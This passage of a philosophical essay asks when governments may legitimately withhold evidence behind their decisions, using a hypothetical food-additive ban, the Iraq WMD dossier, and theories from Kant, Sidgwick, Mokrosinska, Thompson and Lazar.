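3. Therefore, legitimacy is transparent.

He complains that "settle" is unclear. If it means that the answer won't change, legitimacy doesn't settle anything, since a government can lose its legitimacy. If it means that further deliberation is pointless, that is wrong too, because people sensibly go on arguing about legitimate governments. If it means that we know what to do, the objection is circular. It could also mean that our reasons favour one course of action, but then the second premise relies on the claim that you can't have a reason to do something unless you can find out that you should do it. Anyone who doubts that legitimacy is transparent will probably doubt this as well.

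He also denies that legitimacy has only one role, and compares it to university grades. If grades only recorded merit, we could conclude that examiners should mark anonymously. But grades also encourage students, and a tutor who knows that a student is close to giving up may have a reason to mark her differently. So we can't conclude that marking should always be anonymous, even if the main purpose of grades is to record merit. Similarly, if we also use legitimacy to criticise, we can't conclude that it must be transparent.

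A defender of Peter can accept this and still have a good complaint. Anthony, the conscript who can't find out why his war is just, has to decide whether to report to the barracks, and legitimacy's second use doesn't help him decide. His leaders may have the right to send him, but he can't act on a right he can't detect. They have left him without the guidance he needed from it, though this doesn't prove that they lack the right.

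Peter requires surprisingly little access. According to Prendergast, she requires that some citizens, "minimally one", have access to the grounds of legitimacy. Brinkmann notes that this is compatible with his own view. It also allows a great deal of secrecy, since the food agency's toxicologists have read the report and are presumably citizens. Her objection therefore counts against Parliament's lucky decision and the panicking flight attendant, but not against officials who know the grounds for their decision and keep them secret.

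One could strengthen the requirement so that people other than the toxicologists need access to the evidence, since legitimacy is supposed to settle matters between people who disagree, and what the toxicologists know settles nothing for the manufacturer. That seems right, but anyone who argues this has to say who else needs access, and why those people and not everyone. In a later book, Peter argues that legitimacy depends partly on respect for the citizens' will and partly on how decision-making responds to the evidence about what there is most reason to do. An agency that bans an additive because its tests found harm does respond to the evidence, even if it keeps the tests secret, but the bakers could not tell it apart from an agency that ignored its tests.

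### Can people support what they can't assess?

If "settling" means reaching agreement, the objection becomes an argument about coordination, which Brinkmann traces to the philosopher Allen Buchanan. People give an institution moral support when they back it because they think it deserves backing. For example, a villager gives the water board moral support if she pays her bill because she thinks the board is fair, rather than for fear of the bailiffs. Institutions with moral support can do more and meet less resistance. But people have to support the same institution, since two rival boards that both claimed the village's loyalty would mostly obstruct each other.

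1. A legitimate institution must be able to operate effectively.
2. An institution can operate effectively only if it has coordinated moral support.
3. People can coordinate their moral support only if their conception of legitimacy is transparent.
4. Therefore, legitimate institutions require a transparent conception of legitimacy.

Brinkmann replies that the word "effectively" is ambiguous. If it means that an institution achieves its aims fairly reliably, the second premise looks false, because plenty of institutions rely on habit, self-interest and fear instead. If it means something more demanding, such as lasting stability that people willingly uphold, moral support may well be necessary, but then the first premise is doubtful. He imagines a feminist politician who thinks that abolishing patriarchy is worth some loss of stability. She could be right, and her government could be legitimate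 without everyone's moral support.

The third premise seems weaker still. Brinkmann himself observes that people can give moral support to evil institutions. A whole village could unite behind a water board that is slowly poisoning it, as long as nobody knows. As in Rawls's argument from stability, people's belief in the board is enough, so the argument is mostly about perceived legitimacy. It does give the food agency some reason to worry, though. Inspectors can't visit every bakery every week, so the ban depends on bakers mostly policing themselves, and some will be less careful about a danger that nobody will describe to them.

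### As much transparency as possible

Brinkmann objects to a weaker demand than full transparency, namely that as many people as possible should be in a position to know, in as many cases as possible, what a theory of legitimacy requires. He argues that its supporters can no longer reject a rival theory, as Peter does, just because people sometimes cannot know what it requires. They also need to justify replacing a prohibition with a target, which is like moving from "don't kill" to "kill as few people as necessary". His most serious objection is that they would have to prefer crude theories to better ones. The simple theory of property is easier to apply than any theory a thoughtful person would hold, but that is hardly a reason to believe it. Brinkmann allows that transparency may count in a theory's favour as long as we weigh it against other things.

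These objections concern the choice between theories of legitimacy. A baker who asks the agency to publish its report wants to know more about this ban, whichever theory is right. Similarly, you can think that the correct standard for medical negligence is complicated and hard to apply, and still think that hospitals should keep good records and show them to patients. If anything, a complicated standard makes the records more important.

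Brinkmann considers two other ways to save transparency. We could count knowledge as realistically accessible even if it takes years to acquire, as quantum mechanics does. But such knowledge can't guide people or bring them together now, which was the point of asking for transparency. Or we could say that only reasonable people need to be able to tell. Then either we define "reasonable" to get the answer we want, or we use the word in its ordinary sense, in which case Johnson is reasonable and still can't see what his college did. Neither proposal would help the bakers. Even if they were reasonable and studied toxicology for ten years, they still couldn't read the report in the cabinet.

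### Orders that bind whatever they contain

Brinkmann allows that a decision can be legitimate even if people can't assess it. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, goes further and argues that democratic authority includes a right to keep secrets. She is answering Christopher Kutz, who says that citizens can't authorise state actions they know nothing about.

Mokrosinska starts from a feature of authority that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called content-independence. You should follow a friend's advice to drive on the left only if it is a good idea, but you should obey a law requiring it because it is the law. Philosophers have often explained democratic authority this way, since people who disagree about the best rule can still accept one because an elected assembly chose it.

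1. A democratic decision binds citizens because of where it came from, and not because of its content.
2. So citizens can authorise a decision without assessing its content.
3. So they can authorise it without knowing its content.
4. So they can authorise it even if the state is hiding its content from them.

Citizens have to know what she calls the decision's pedigree, meaning that the right body made it in the right way. She thinks their ignorance of anything else about the decision does not reduce its authority.

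Mokrosinska denies that states have any privacy against their own citizens, because they act on the citizens' behalf. Similarly, a stockbroker who loses your savings can't claim that what she did with them is private. The state's right to secrecy comes instead from the citizens it keeps secrets from. If you ask a friend to keep the plans for your birthday party from you, you give him a right to hide the letter about them, and you take on a duty not to read it. Citizens likewise grant authority to the state, and they can take it back.

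She also accepts that an authority must be able to communicate with the people it directs. Bakers couldn't follow a ban on an additive that the agency refused to name. Secret instructions to spies meet this condition, because the spies know the instructions and nobody else has to follow them. For the same reason, she defends only shallow secrets. When the state stamps a file "classified", it tells people to keep out, but they can't obey that instruction if they don't suspect the file exists.

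This reasoning seems to favour the food agency, because its ban is public and only the evidence is secret. If a rule can bind bakers whatever its merits, they apparently don't need to see the evidence for its merits.

### How would anyone know that the agency kept to its limits?

Mokrosinska holds that decisions bind only if they stay within certain procedural and substantive limits, such as respect for equality. But whether a decision stays within a substantive limit depends on its content. Suppose you tell your stockbroker to buy whatever she likes except tobacco shares. You have then authorised hundreds of purchases that you will never hear about. But if you never see a statement, you can't tell whether a particular purchase was authorised. Mokrosinska's argument shows that you can authorise something without knowing what it is, but not that you can tell whether you have authorised it.

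She raises this problem herself and answers that officials can open the files once they are no longer sensitive, or show them sooner to an oversight committee that acts for citizens. That may well be a good answer, but it depends on somebody outside the agency eventually looking at the content.

The additive raises the same problem as the secret map of the constable's streets, because the agency has power only over dangerous additives. The legislature could change this by making the agency's finding final, like a referee's decision in football, where a penalty stands even if the replay shows that there was no foul. The ban would then bind the bakers even if the agency had made a mistake, and they wouldn't need the report to know that they were bound. But nobody thinks that players should accept a penalty from a referee who took a bribe, and spectators may be unable to tell a bribed decision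 from an honest mistake.

Content-independence is also most convincing where having a rule matters more than which rule it is. Drivers can use either side of the road, for example, as long as they all use the same one. The bread additive is different, because if it is harmless, nobody gains anything from all the bakers giving it up together. The agency has a better claim to obedience if it is more likely than the bakers to be right about poisons.

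That is close to the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, which Peter discusses. Raz holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would on their own. Bakers already have a reason not to poison anyone, so a competent agency can serve them well without showing them its files. But expertise isn't enough to give someone authority. Peter cites David Estlund's reply to the expert: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" A financial adviser may know how you should save for retirement, but you don't have to obey her. The statute gives the food agency authority, at least over dangerous additives. Whether the agency is also an expert depends on how good its tests are, and the tests are in the report.

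### A doctrine for the few

The food agency says openly why it banned the additive and why it won't publish the report. The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended a deeper kind of secrecy, in which people conceal the moral principle they are acting on. He thought an action could be right if done in secret but wrong if done openly. A ticket inspector who lets one poor passenger travel free may do some good, provided the other passengers don't find out.

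Sidgwick knew that most people reject the opinion that secrecy can make an action right, and he thought that utilitarians had strong reasons not to persuade them otherwise. He concluded that the opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". The passage appears in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* (2006). A longer extract on the blog ombhurbhuva (2018) includes his worry that concealment usually damages a person's habit of telling the truth.

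Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that if consequences determine what is right, it must sometimes be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Brad Hooker, who holds that moral rules must be fit for everyone to know and teach, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010). He points out that on their kind of view, an action can be right although others ought to blame you for it and even punish you. He also notes that they accept strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

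Sidgwick's doctrine would allow the agency to keep its report secret whenever that did more good than harm. But it would also allow secrecy to any official who was sincerely mistaken about the good he was doing. Sidgwick wanted to confine such doctrines to "an enlightened few", but nobody else can tell whether the few are enlightened if they keep their principles secret.

It is surprisingly hard to say why officials must never hide their real reasons. In *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), a chapter of his book *Secret Government*, Brian Kogelmann considers a ban on false rationales, which would forbid a utilitarian official to defend her policy in terms of natural rights, for example. He finds that supporters of the ban have given little argument for it. He looks for one in the work of Williams, who detested secret utilitarians, but concludes that none of the arguments he finds there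 succeeds.

There may be a better argument that nobody has found yet. Even if there isn't, a particular false rationale can be wrong for its own reasons. Suppose the agency banned the additive to protect small bakeries from factories and only pretended that the additive was poisonous. The legislature never gave the agency the power to ban additives for that purpose, so the ban would be illegitimate even if officials may sometimes disguise their moral theories. As long as the report stayed secret, it would be very hard for anyone to detect the deception.

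Kogelmann does not oppose publicity in general. In another chapter, *Putting the Philosopher in the Model* (2021), he discusses Rawls's demand that people in a just society have access to the philosopher's whole theory of that society, which would include Rawls's own books. He thinks this demand involves deep trade-offs but helps achieve worthwhile ends.

### The burnt exam papers

Now suppose that the agency is honest and competent, and that its report shows the additive to be dangerous. If Brinkmann is right, the ban can be legitimate even though no baker can know that it is. The bakers may even have authorised it, through a legislature that openly let the agency act on confidential tests. They can still say that they have no way to tell this ban from a bad one, but that doesn't by itself make the ban bad.

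It doesn't follow that the agency may keep them in that position. Suppose a fire destroys a student's exam paper just after the examiner has failed her. The mark may have been fair, although nobody can check it any more, but that doesn't give the examiner the right to burn the next batch of papers. Johnson couldn't see what was happening to Smith because of his own blind spots, and nobody had hidden anything from him. The bakers can't assess the ban because the agency won't let them read the report. The agency is doing this to them in addition to imposing the ban, and it has to justify both.

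The agency justifies its secrecy by saying that readers would learn how to hurt people. This may be a good reason to withhold the doses and the method of preparation, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold who paid for the tests or how many earlier tests found nothing. If the agency hides these too, its secrecy may be wrong even though its ban is right, and the bakers should then ask for the rest of the report before they ask the agency to lift the ban.

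## Is it enough that the decision-makers meant well?

Officials who won't publish their evidence often point to their good intentions instead. The head of the food agency might tell the bakers on television that she eats bread too, that nobody paid her, and that she banned the additive only because she thought it would hurt people. Even if all of this is true, and the bakers are less angry once they know she meant well, they still won't know whether she is right about the additive.

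### Right given what?

*Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, starts with someone who takes candy from a baby and throws it in the dirt for fun. He doesn't know that the candy contains a deadly poison, so he has saved the baby's life by behaving selfishly. A kinder person who let the baby eat it would have shown good character, but the baby would have died.

The philosopher Derek Parfit dealt with such cases by distinguishing several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for the person to do it knowing all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong for her to do it believing what the available evidence gives her decisive reasons to believe, assuming those beliefs were true. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong assuming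 her actual beliefs about the facts were true.

The ban might be right in the same three senses. It is right given the facts if the additive is dangerous. It is right given the evidence if the agency's tests strongly support the conclusion that the additive is dangerous, even if better tests clear it ten years later. And it is right given the director's beliefs if she sincerely thinks the additive is dangerous, even if she misread a decimal point and the tests found no danger.

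Her good intentions can at most make the ban right given her beliefs. They don't change the additive or the test results. They don't even guarantee that the ban is right given her beliefs. Suppose she thinks the additive is harmless but bans it because she wants people to eat fresher bread. She means well, but she knows that the legislature gave her no power to do this.

Secrecy complicates the middle case because "the available evidence" could mean the agency's or the public's. The Philosophers' Magazine distinguishes what someone ought to do given the evidence available from what she ought to do given the evidence available to her. The ban may be right given what the agency has read, even though the bakers have little reason to think so from what they have read, and both sides can be reasoning well.

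The article also considers keeping a single sense of "wrong" and asking what someone ought to do "given only" certain facts. It concludes that this probably makes no sense, because the importance of any fact depends on others. If a child is drowning in front of you, you ought to jump in, unless two more are drowning behind you. The same problem arises when an agency releases one alarming result from its file. The result may be genuine, and the director may have released it in good faith, but whether it supports a ban depends on the results of the other trials.

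### Right intention in war

The longest-running philosophical debate about good intentions concerns war. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas held that a just war needs a legitimate authority to wage it, a just cause, and a right intention. A ruler who attacked a guilty enemy out of greed would fail the last test even if he passed the others. Later writers added that the war must have a reasonable prospect of success, be a last resort, and not do disproportionate harm.

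Even if the conscript Anthony's leaders meant well, their intentions count for very little, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war, which Lazar also wrote. A just cause gives a state weighty reasons to fight, and authorisation by the community can add more. A government that fights without that authorisation commits a further wrong, because it uses the community's name and resources and exposes its members to risk. But Lazar thinks that intentions may be irrelevant, and that at most bad ones are a reason against fighting, so good intentions never add a reason to fight.

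Some philosophers doubt that bad intentions make a war wrong. *War for the Wrong Reasons* (Blum and Goldberg, 2014) reports Frances Kamm's argument that a nation can rightly start a war for the wrong reasons. One of her conditions is that starting the war and fighting it properly will achieve a goal that would be a just cause. Suppose a president stops a massacre across the border only to win votes in a border province. The villagers he rescues have little reason to wish he hadn't intervened. Someone who thinks his motive taints the war can still agree that a purer motive couldn't have justified it if there had been no massacre to stop.

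Good intentions also do not correct a mistaken estimate of the danger. Leaders have to decide before they know how things will turn out, so Lazar says they should weigh expected harms, meaning harms multiplied by their probability. Suppose a government fears that a hostile neighbour will kill 100,000 people, and that a war to prevent this would kill 50,000. If the attack is certain, the war prevents more deaths than it causes. If the chance of an attack is one in five, the expected loss from doing nothing is 20,000 deaths, and the war looks disproportionate. Lazar points out that few people outside philosophy would simply add up deaths like this, and neither would many deontologists, who think that more than consequences matters. But the probability matters on more careful methods too. A minister who sincerely mistakes a possible attack for a certain one can therefore make an unjustified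 war appear justified.

### The wise and benign dictator

The decision-makers might be wise as well as kind, and usually right. Lazar says that you would still have good reason to overthrow a wise and benign dictator, just because he is a dictator. He governs well, but he stands above you and your fellow citizens, and none of you has a share in deciding how he uses his power. Lazar also doubts that such a ruler would stay wise for long, since in practice people rarely use illegitimate power well.

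If the dictator confiscates a dangerous driver's car, the driver may have no good objection, because he shouldn't have been on the road. Lazar thinks everyone else can still object, since they have a collective right to settle who exercises power over them and how. Similarly, if the additive really is poisonous, the manufacturer may have no complaint, but the public can still object if the agency exceeded its powers.

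Besides good results, the dictator would have to offer a "justifying explanation", which would show both that he had decided rightly and how and why he came to act. Proof only that he had decided rightly would be what Lazar calls a "mere justification". A university study that showed, a year after the ban, that the additive was harmful would likewise leave out how and why anyone came to act.

Declaring good intentions doesn't even justify a ban, because a well-meant ban may be a mistake. It explains only a little about how the ban came about, since a director could truthfully say "I wanted to protect you" whether they had read the whole report or only its title.

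Lazar wants officials to act for the right reasons, particularly when they act in the community's name. The public cannot observe an official's motives, and people often invent reasons for what they have already done. But Lazar argues that people in institutions can explain their decisions without analysing their private motives. They can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, what rationale someone presented at the time, and whether they treated similar cases alike. Much of this is recorded in writing. A baker who learned that the agency had approved a near-identical additive from another firm a month earlier would have grounds for a complaint, even if the director meant well.

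### Believing it beyond doubt

In September 2002, Tony Blair's government published a dossier summarising secret intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The public could read the conclusions but not the reports behind them. In the foreword, Blair wrote that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The following March, the House of Commons voted by 412 to 149 for military action. After the invasion, investigators found no stockpiles.

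Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led the official *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004). His committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion or culpable negligence. It did find that the judgements in the government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons had gone to the outer limits of the available intelligence, though not beyond them. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had warned in its own assessments that some of the material was thin. The dossier didn't make these warnings clear enough, which Butler's committee called a serious weakness. Readers may therefore have thought the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

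Some of the sources were also unreliable. Butler's committee reported that checks after the war had thrown doubt on a high proportion of the human sources. One report that influenced the drafting came from a new source, and MI6, the foreign intelligence service, withheld it from the defence intelligence experts who could have judged whether it was credible. Butler's committee thought MI6 was wrong to withhold the report, which MI6 later withdrew. So secrecy kept this evidence not only from the public but also from experts inside the government who might have caught the mistake.

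Sir John Chilcot's *The Report of the Iraq Inquiry* (2016) was harsher about the decision. He and his colleagues concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that the government had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence didn't justify. They thought the Joint Intelligence Committee should have told Blair that the intelligence had not established his claims beyond doubt. They expressly did not question that Blair believed what he wrote in the foreword, but they observed that it rested on his beliefs, which differed from the committee's judgements.

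That last observation applies Parfit's distinction to one sentence from the government. The sentence was true given Blair's beliefs, since he had claimed only to believe it, but Iraq in fact had no such stockpiles. The evidence made it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had weapons, as many people with access to intelligence did, but not to be certain. Members of Parliament had to decide how much risk justified a war, so they needed to know how strong the evidence was, but Blair sincerely told them how strongly he felt about it.

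The finding that Blair believed his own case is a weak defence of the decision, and many opponents of the war have never accepted that he was sincere. The finding also came very late, thirteen years after the invasion. Chilcot could assess Blair's good faith because he had read files that the public hadn't, including minutes of Cabinet meetings that ministers had refused to release.

### Blame and trust

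Good intentions affect how much blame someone deserves. If Blair had known that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, he would have started a war on a lie. If he believed what he said, his critics have to accuse him of overconfidence instead, which is a different charge but still serious when lives are at stake. Similarly, a food agency director who forged the tests should be prosecuted, while one who misread them in good faith may only need better statistical advice. The person who let the baby eat the poisoned candy deserves sympathy, provided the wrapper didn't carry a warning.

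Good intentions also help to make someone trustworthy. An official who wants to protect people will look for her own mistakes and will probably admit them when she finds them. One who took a bribe to ban a harmful additive may later take another to ban a safe one. People who live under an agency's decisions for years therefore have good reason to care about its motives, even if its latest decision was correct.

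A club's treasurer needs to be competent with figures as well as honest, and the members can rely on his honesty only if they have some evidence of it. If they know nothing about him, they would be sensible to ask for the accounts, however honest he is.

### What a ban tells a citizen

Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 10% chance that an additive is dangerous. An honest agency with good tests bans 90% of dangerous additives and mistakenly bans 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such additives, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe, so the agency would ban 90 of each. When the citizen hears that the agency has banned the additive, she should therefore raise her estimate from 10% to 50%, even though she hasn't seen any of the agency's report.

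Now suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agency has other motives, such as pleasing a rival manufacturer, and bans half of all additives whether or not they are dangerous. She has to average the two possibilities.

| What the citizen believes about the agency | Bans among 100 dangerous additives | Bans among 900 safe additives | Chance that a banned additive is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
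| It is honest and has good tests | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| It has other motives | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Either is equally likely | 70 | 270 | about 21% |

In the last row, 70 of the 340 banned additives are dangerous, or about 21%. She can still infer something from the ban, but much less than before.

The agency's real motives don't affect this calculation. Even if the director is entirely honest, the citizen should still stop at 21%, because she can't tell this director from a corrupt one. Lazar argues more generally that if we don't know how someone reaches decisions about us, we must assign some substantial probability to the process being unreliable. The director can fix this only by letting people see something that a corrupt director couldn't easily fake, such as her record on earlier additives or an outside reviewer's findings.

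The ban should even make the citizen more suspicious. An honest agency bans 180 additives in 1,000, while an agency with other motives bans 500, so a ban is more typical of the second. If she first thought the agency had a 50% chance of being honest, she should now lower that to about 26%. An honest agency can therefore lose trust by doing its job if it keeps its evidence secret.

Small doubts about the agency's honesty also have a large effect. If she is 90% sure that it is honest, a ban raises the chance of danger to about 41%, still well below 50%. A well-meaning agency with useless tests is no better for her than the agency with other motives. If its tests are so poor that it bans half of all additives, safe or dangerous, she learns nothing about the additive from a ban.

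These numbers are invented, and a citizen with some experience of the agency would choose others. They also concern only what she has reason to believe. If Brinkmann is right, the ban can be legitimate even though she can't tell that it is. But the agency can't settle her doubts by insisting on its good faith, because an agency of either kind would do that.

### Would people accept reasons alone?

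An official might reply that most people don't do this arithmetic and will accept a decision if given a decent explanation. There is some evidence for this. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin, Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam gave people short written stories about representatives making decisions in schools. In some versions, the representatives decided openly. In others, they decided behind closed doors, and in some of these they carefully justified the decision afterwards.

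Careful justification after a closed meeting could make people more willing to accept the procedure. Opening the meeting increased acceptance more only when the representatives behaved much as theorists of deliberation would like, which real committees seldom do. In a separate experiment the same year, Jenny de Fine Licht found that the effect of openness also depends on the policy area, though not in a simple way. Results from schools may therefore not apply to decisions about poison in bread, let alone war.

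*Artificial intelligence, transparency, and public decision-making* (de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht, 2020) gives several reasons why people might prefer not to watch decisions being made. Real decision-making often disappoints those who see it, because officials muddle through when the public expects them to weigh every option. An audience can also make the decision worse, because officials become reluctant to change their minds or ask questions that might look stupid, and some care more about avoiding blame than finding the best answer. Full information can overwhelm people with detail. The paper mentions a sketch from the comedy show *Little Britain* in which an official answers a claimant with "Computer says no". Showing him an impenetrable algorithm would hardly help, because he wants a reason he can understand.

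They conclude that if perceived legitimacy is the goal, governments that use AI should generally publish their reasons and keep much of the process private. But they admit that their analysis rests on many assumptions and guesses, and they don't object to giving auditors and researchers fuller access. Knowing they will have to give reasons may also make officials decide more carefully.

One difficulty is that officials may decide for one reason and afterwards construct a better one for the public, which economists call window-dressing. de Fine Licht and de Fine Licht reply that people behave less badly behind closed doors than we imagine. They cite Naurin's work on lobbyists in the European Union, who have to present serious, well-reasoned arguments even in private. But a lobbyist can argue very well for a conclusion that his client paid for. The Iraq dossier also shows that officials can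 mislead people with reasons that they believe themselves.

The experiments measure whether people accept a decision, but people can accept one that nobody had the right to make. Participants in the school study had only the stories, so they could not check whether the facts behind a persuasive justification were true, just as the bakers cannot check the agency's press release. The food agency could run the same experiment on its ban and get equally encouraging answers even if its report contained no evidence.

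## On what conditions may evidence be withheld?

The food agency admits that it is hiding a report and gives a reason. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant suggested a test for officials who act on grounds they don't publish. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule a person follows in doing it, is "incompatible with publicity". In his examples, people can't admit to their rule without ruining their plan.

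Kant's test doesn't require anyone to publish anything. If the police announced that they would raid a mafia boss's house on Tuesday, they would find it empty. But they could safely announce a policy of raiding houses without warning when they have good grounds, since the mafia would learn very little from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case in its entry on publicity to show that a secret action can pass the test if it falls under a policy that officials could avow. The food agency seems to be in the same position as the police, since it has more or less announced that it doesn't publish information that would help people poison others. Most bakers would probably approve of that policy.

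### How general may the rule be?

Suppose the agency withholds reports whose weakest trials would embarrass it. It couldn't announce that, but it could publicly describe the same practice as withholding reports when publication would harm the public. Kant doesn't say how general the wording may be. As the encyclopedia's entry points out, the test forbids too much if officials have to word their rules very narrowly, since police couldn't announce the date of a raid beforehand. It forbids almost nothing if officials may be as vague as they like. A sensible minimum would be a rule specific enough for an outsider to predict which reports the agency will withhold.

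Even then, passing the test doesn't make an action right, as Kant himself said. In one of his examples, a large state wants to annex a small one that lies across its territory. It can't announce the plan, because other small states would unite against it. But a state so powerful that nobody could stop it might announce the plan and carry it out anyway.

The philosopher David Luban suggested a correction in 1996. If publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only when the people who would defeat it have decent grounds for doing so. The small states have every right to unite, but the mafia has no right to a warning, and poisoners have no right to learn the harmful dose of the additive. The agency's wish to hide the dose from them is therefore no sign of injustice. If, however, the agency hides who paid for the tests because the manufacturer might use this to challenge the ban,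 it is trying to prevent something the manufacturer is entitled to do.

### Officials who expect to be found out

The public in Kant's test is rational and imaginary, so an official can apply the test privately and will probably decide that her own policy passes. Luban thought the best way to get policies that could withstand publicity was to make publicity more likely. If the agency must open its files in five years, the director has a reason to ask now why only one trial out of five found any harm. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020) makes the related point that agencies' and judges' decisions can improve when they have to give public reasons.

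Exposure can also make officials more secretive. According to the encyclopedia, civil servants who know that citizens can request their documents may stop writing things down and talk instead. Citizens then get files that leave out important discussions. A toxicology laboratory can't easily run its trials without written records, but the people who decide what to do about the results can deliberate without them. A duty to disclose is therefore much less useful without a duty to keep records.

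### Debating a secret without revealing it

In 1999, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the dilemma that citizens can't evaluate some policies because evaluating them in public would defeat them. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) gives the example of the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before Pearl Harbor. If they had published the messages they decoded, they would soon have been unable to read any more.

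Thompson's solution, developed earlier with Amy Gutmann, is second-order publicity. Officials keep the content secret but admit the secrecy and explain it, and citizens debate whether it is necessary and what form it should take. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two separate arguments in Thompson's essay. One is that secrecy is justified if it is necessary, and the other is that it is justified if the public can debate it. She suspects that the argument from necessity relies on hypothetical consent, because Thompson says that citizens might well agree to such policies if they had the chance. The director can imagine that consent on her own, just as she can apply Kant's test on her own, but a debate has to take place, and citizens may reject the secrecy.

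For the additive, somebody has to decide which kinds of information may stay secret. If the agency does this alone, it is judging its own case. The legislature could instead pass a law that lets the agency withhold only what would help a poisoner and requires it to publish the rest. Legislators can debate such a law without seeing the reports. They can also hear from toxicologists, who may tell them that the dangerous doses are already in textbooks. Chinen similarly argues that secrecy about spying protects much less when outsiders already know the method.

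The timing also matters, because legislators who define the category before the agency has tested anything don't know which manufacturer it will hurt or which official it will embarrass. If they wait until the agency has a weak report, someone may be tempted to design the category around it.

Once a category of evidence has been barred from disclosure, someone has to check whether a particular report belongs in it, because people can debate the category for years without discovering that it includes an embarrassing document. *Government in secret*, written for the Los Angeles Times by a senator who had chaired a hearing on the subject, describes an American memo on interrogation that officials classified although nothing in it could have harmed national security. The official who had run classification policy from 2002 to 2007 testified that the classification showed "either profound ignorance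 of or deep contempt for" the rules.

The reviewer also needs the power to order a release, and the agency has to obey. Mokrosinska describes a case in which Serbia's Information Commissioner ordered the country's intelligence agency to give a Belgrade campaign group the information it had requested. The agency refused, and in 2013 the European Court of Human Rights found that the refusal had violated the group's right to receive information. Mokrosinska concludes from such cases that if national law settles what people have a right to know, it also settles what the state may hide, so the state sets the limits of its own secrecy. The bakers can at least vote against the legislators who set those limits.

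Thompson conceded that citizens might learn too little from such a debate to give valid authorisation. The bakers, for example, may approve of keeping dangerous doses secret without knowing whether this additive has one.

### Necessity

In *Necessary but Illegitimate*, Mokrosinska (2022) raises the more basic objection that necessity can't give officials the authority to keep a secret, even if citizens have debated the matter and agree that the secret is necessary.

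She distinguishes two forms of the argument from necessity. In the first, secrecy protects the survival of the state, as when an army hides its positions to avoid attack. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, on the ground that self-preservation is the most fundamental business of democratic government. The public knew nothing about the project, and even many people who worked on it didn't know what they were making.

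In the other form, secrecy allows the government to do its job. If a finance minister announces on Friday that she will devalue the currency on Monday, people will try to sell it over the weekend. The state would survive this, but the policy would fail. The food agency makes this kind of argument, because publishing its evidence would show people how to use the poison that the ban is meant to protect them from.

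The two forms overlap, and officials may be tempted to move from the more modest to the more dramatic. Mokrosinska describes how governments have come to treat migration, energy, public health and finance as matters of security. Britain's Security Service Act of 1989 gives the security service the job of safeguarding the nation's economic well-being. A government could easily treat the bread supply as a security matter too.

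Both arguments weigh the benefits of secrecy against the citizens' right to hold officials to account. This is difficult if officials must respect that right whatever the consequences. Many moral philosophers compromise by saying that such rights hold unless the consequences of respecting them are worse than some threshold. Mokrosinska, following the legal theorists Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon, thinks that this threshold will shift wherever it is set.

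Suppose a government promises to withhold evidence only when publishing it would endanger at least 1,000 lives. Then it discovers a threat to 500. Letting 500 people die to keep to the threshold seems wrong, so the government lowers it to 500. The next threat endangers 200. Each step looks humane, but after enough of them the government can withhold almost anything. The legal scholar Mark Tushnet makes the same point about laws that list the emergencies in which a government may suspend the law. If an emergency isn't on the list, the government can say that it has to suspend the list as well.

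After the attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris in 2015, the French government invoked emergency powers that let the police search homes and impose house arrest without asking a judge first. Two weeks later, world leaders met in the city for a climate summit, and the government used the same powers against climate activists.

Mokrosinska argues that necessity can't be a source of authority, because authority requires rules that can be stated in advance, and nobody can state in advance what necessity will require. She thinks this also defeats Thompson's proposal, which asks citizens to debate whether a secret is necessary, because their agreement can't turn necessity into a rule.

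Her argument seems too strong for the case of the additive. Harel and Sharon developed it for torture, where it is quite convincing. A state that writes an exception into its ban on torture arguably becomes worse even if it never uses the exception. But hardly anyone believes that officials must publish everything in all circumstances, so a law that lets the agency hide a dangerous dose may not violate any unconditional principle.

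The threshold for secrecy also shifts most easily when the people who want secrecy can change it. An agency faces a real limit if only the legislature can widen the category of secret information, and has to do so in public, though legislators can panic too. Mokrosinska's criticism is therefore most damaging to laws that let an agency withhold whatever it considers necessary.

Mokrosinska's own defence of secrecy rests on content-independent authority instead, but it covers only shallow secrets, so in practice her position is close to Thompson's. The Polish government refused to confirm or deny that the CIA had run secret prisons on its territory between 2002 and 2004, saying that national security required secrecy. Mokrosinska denies that this secrecy was legitimate, since citizens didn't know there was anything to ask about and it concealed the abuse of prisoners. Thompson would have to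 reject it as well, because citizens can't debate a secret they don't know exists.

### The Cabinet minutes

The British government refused to release the minutes of the Cabinet's March 2003 discussion of military action in Iraq. The Freedom of Information Act lets ministers veto a disclosure in exceptional circumstances, and in 2012 the Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, defended the use of this veto. He argued that ministers have to be able to challenge each other in private, and that confidentiality matters most when the issues are most sensitive.

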